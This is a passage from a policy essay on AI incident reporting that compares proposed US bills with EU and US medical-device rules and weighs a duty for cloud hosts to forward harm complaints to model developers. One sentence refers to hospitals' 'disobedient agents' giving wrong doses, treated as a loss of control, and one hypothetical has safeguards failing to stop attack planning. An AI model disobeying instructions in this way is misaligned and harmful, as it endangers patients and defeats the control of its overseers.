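The United States had no federal law of this kind in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them another reason to want prompt reports from hosts. It is unclear whether any of the three would require resellers to make such reports.

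The earlier version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, drops California's rule that stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Under that version, the hospitals' disobedient agents would count even if staff had caught every wrong dose in time.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the July bill would put the main duties on companies that train frontier models and the lightest on those that only use other companies' AI tools. A cloud host does not fit well into either group, because it did not train the model but runs it for thousands of customers. The July version would also have moved the California and New York rules to the federal level, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

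Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) from June, would require a "covered model developer" to report incidents, including near misses in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop a Bedrock customer from planning an attack on a water system, and Amazon happened to notice and closed the account. OpenAI might have to report this near miss even though only Amazon knew about it.

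### What medical-device law does differently

Under Article 14 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, a distributor that receives a complaint from a patient, user or health professional about a suspected incident "shall immediately forward this information to the manufacturer". The distributor does not have to find the cause first. It must also keep a register of complaints. If three distributors each receive a complaint about the same faulty pacemaker, the manufacturer should receive all three.

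American rules (21 CFR Part 803) require less of distributors, which must keep records of incidents but need not report them. Importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and certain malfunctions to the manufacturer, within 30 calendar days of learning of them. Hospitals must also tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. An American manufacturer can therefore learn of all three pacemakers even if no distributor contacts it.

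The European rule would transfer to AI fairly easily in one respect. Customers complain to the company that bills them, whether they bought a pacemaker or a language model, and that company can forward a complaint without understanding the fault. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have heard about the three heart patients soon after the hospitals complained.

The American rule for device importers could also work for foreign AI models. US authorities may find it difficult to enforce a reporting duty against Moonshot in China, but they can easily enforce one against an American company that hosts Kimi K3. That host could notify both the regulator and Moonshot of serious harm, as an importer does for a foreign device.

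The comparison works less well for tracing a failure. A pacemaker's serial number shows which device failed and when it was made, and engineers may be able to examine the device. An AI answer has no serial number, and the closest equivalent is a request number together with the model version, host, time and settings. Even with all of these, the host may have deleted the prompt, or the same prompt may produce the right date next time.

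A distributor also does not normally operate the devices it sells, whereas an AI host runs the model, and its own set-up may have caused the fault. A forwarded complaint would therefore be much more useful if the host added the software and settings it had used. But these details could also be evidence against the host, which gives it a reason to delay. Unlike a distributor, which seldom knows how often patients use a device, the host knows how many requests it has handled, so it can help the developer calculate a failure rate.

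### Should hosts have a similar duty?

The main argument for a duty to report is that no one can see a pattern until someone receives all the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes incident reporting as a way for companies, users and victims to inform the institutions responsible for AI products, so that those institutions can prevent similar harm. If a fault affects one patient per cloud, the hosts are the companies most likely to have the complaints. Voluntary sharing covers mainly security threats, and companies can decline to take part.

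The most obvious objection is confidentiality, since a hospital's complaint may contain a patient's name and diagnosis, and passing on prompts could break a host's promises to its customers. But like pooled counts, a first report could leave out names and prompts. It would only need to add how serious the harm was and a reference number. If OpenAI wanted to see the prompt, it could ask the host to seek the hospital's permission. The developer might still guess which hospital complained if only one had publicly reported such an error, so the law would have to limit what the developer could do with the report.

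The cost of reporting matters more for small companies than for Amazon or Google. A ten-person start-up that hosts open-weight models may not have anyone who can assess complaints, and a router may not know which host caused the problem. Medical distributors can comply partly because they only have to forward complaints. An AI law could likewise require small hosts to forward any complaint that alleges serious harm, without having to investigate it.

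A reporting duty that is too broad could make the useful reports hard to find. Suppose hosts receive 50,000 complaints a month about a model, and ten of them result from one dangerous fault. If the hosts forwarded everything, an engineer who could read 100 a day would need 500 working days. If they forwarded only complaints that alleged serious harm, they might pass on nine of the ten and 1% of the rest. The engineer could read those 509 or so complaints in about five days, and the nine similar ones would be reasonably easy to spot. However, developers would hear about fewer near misses.

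The duty could also discourage hosts from looking for problems. If it began only when a host knew of serious harm, the host could reduce its legal risk by keeping fewer records or making complaints harder to file. Device law partly avoids this by requiring distributors to keep complaint records. For AI, lawmakers could add a rule that a report is not an admission of fault. Samwald and colleagues already recognise this principle for reports under the Code.

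Competition between hosts and developers is harder to deal with. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that Amazon has its own Nova models. Amazon could gain from reporting faults in a rival's model promptly and publicly while keeping quiet about faults in its own serving software. The developer might also misuse the reports. For example, if the reports revealed which hospitals were unhappy with Bedrock, OpenAI's sales staff could offer those hospitals a direct account.

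Representative Jayapal's framework would go further and forbid a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. This would remove much of the conflict, but the framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company". Alternatively, the law could require hosts to send each report to a regulator as well as the developer, and bar developers from using the reports for sales. The regulator could then check whether a host reported faults in other companies' models more readily than faults in its own software.

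These objections are good reasons to keep the duty narrow, but they do not seem strong enough to justify rejecting it. Forwarding a short report of serious harm would cost a large cloud company little, and it would have linked the cases of the three heart patients. Lawmakers could instead require developers to include such a duty in their contracts with resellers. That would work for Claude and GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse to supply a host that does not agree. It would work less well for models whose weights anyone can download, since a host may have no contract with the developer beyond the licence.
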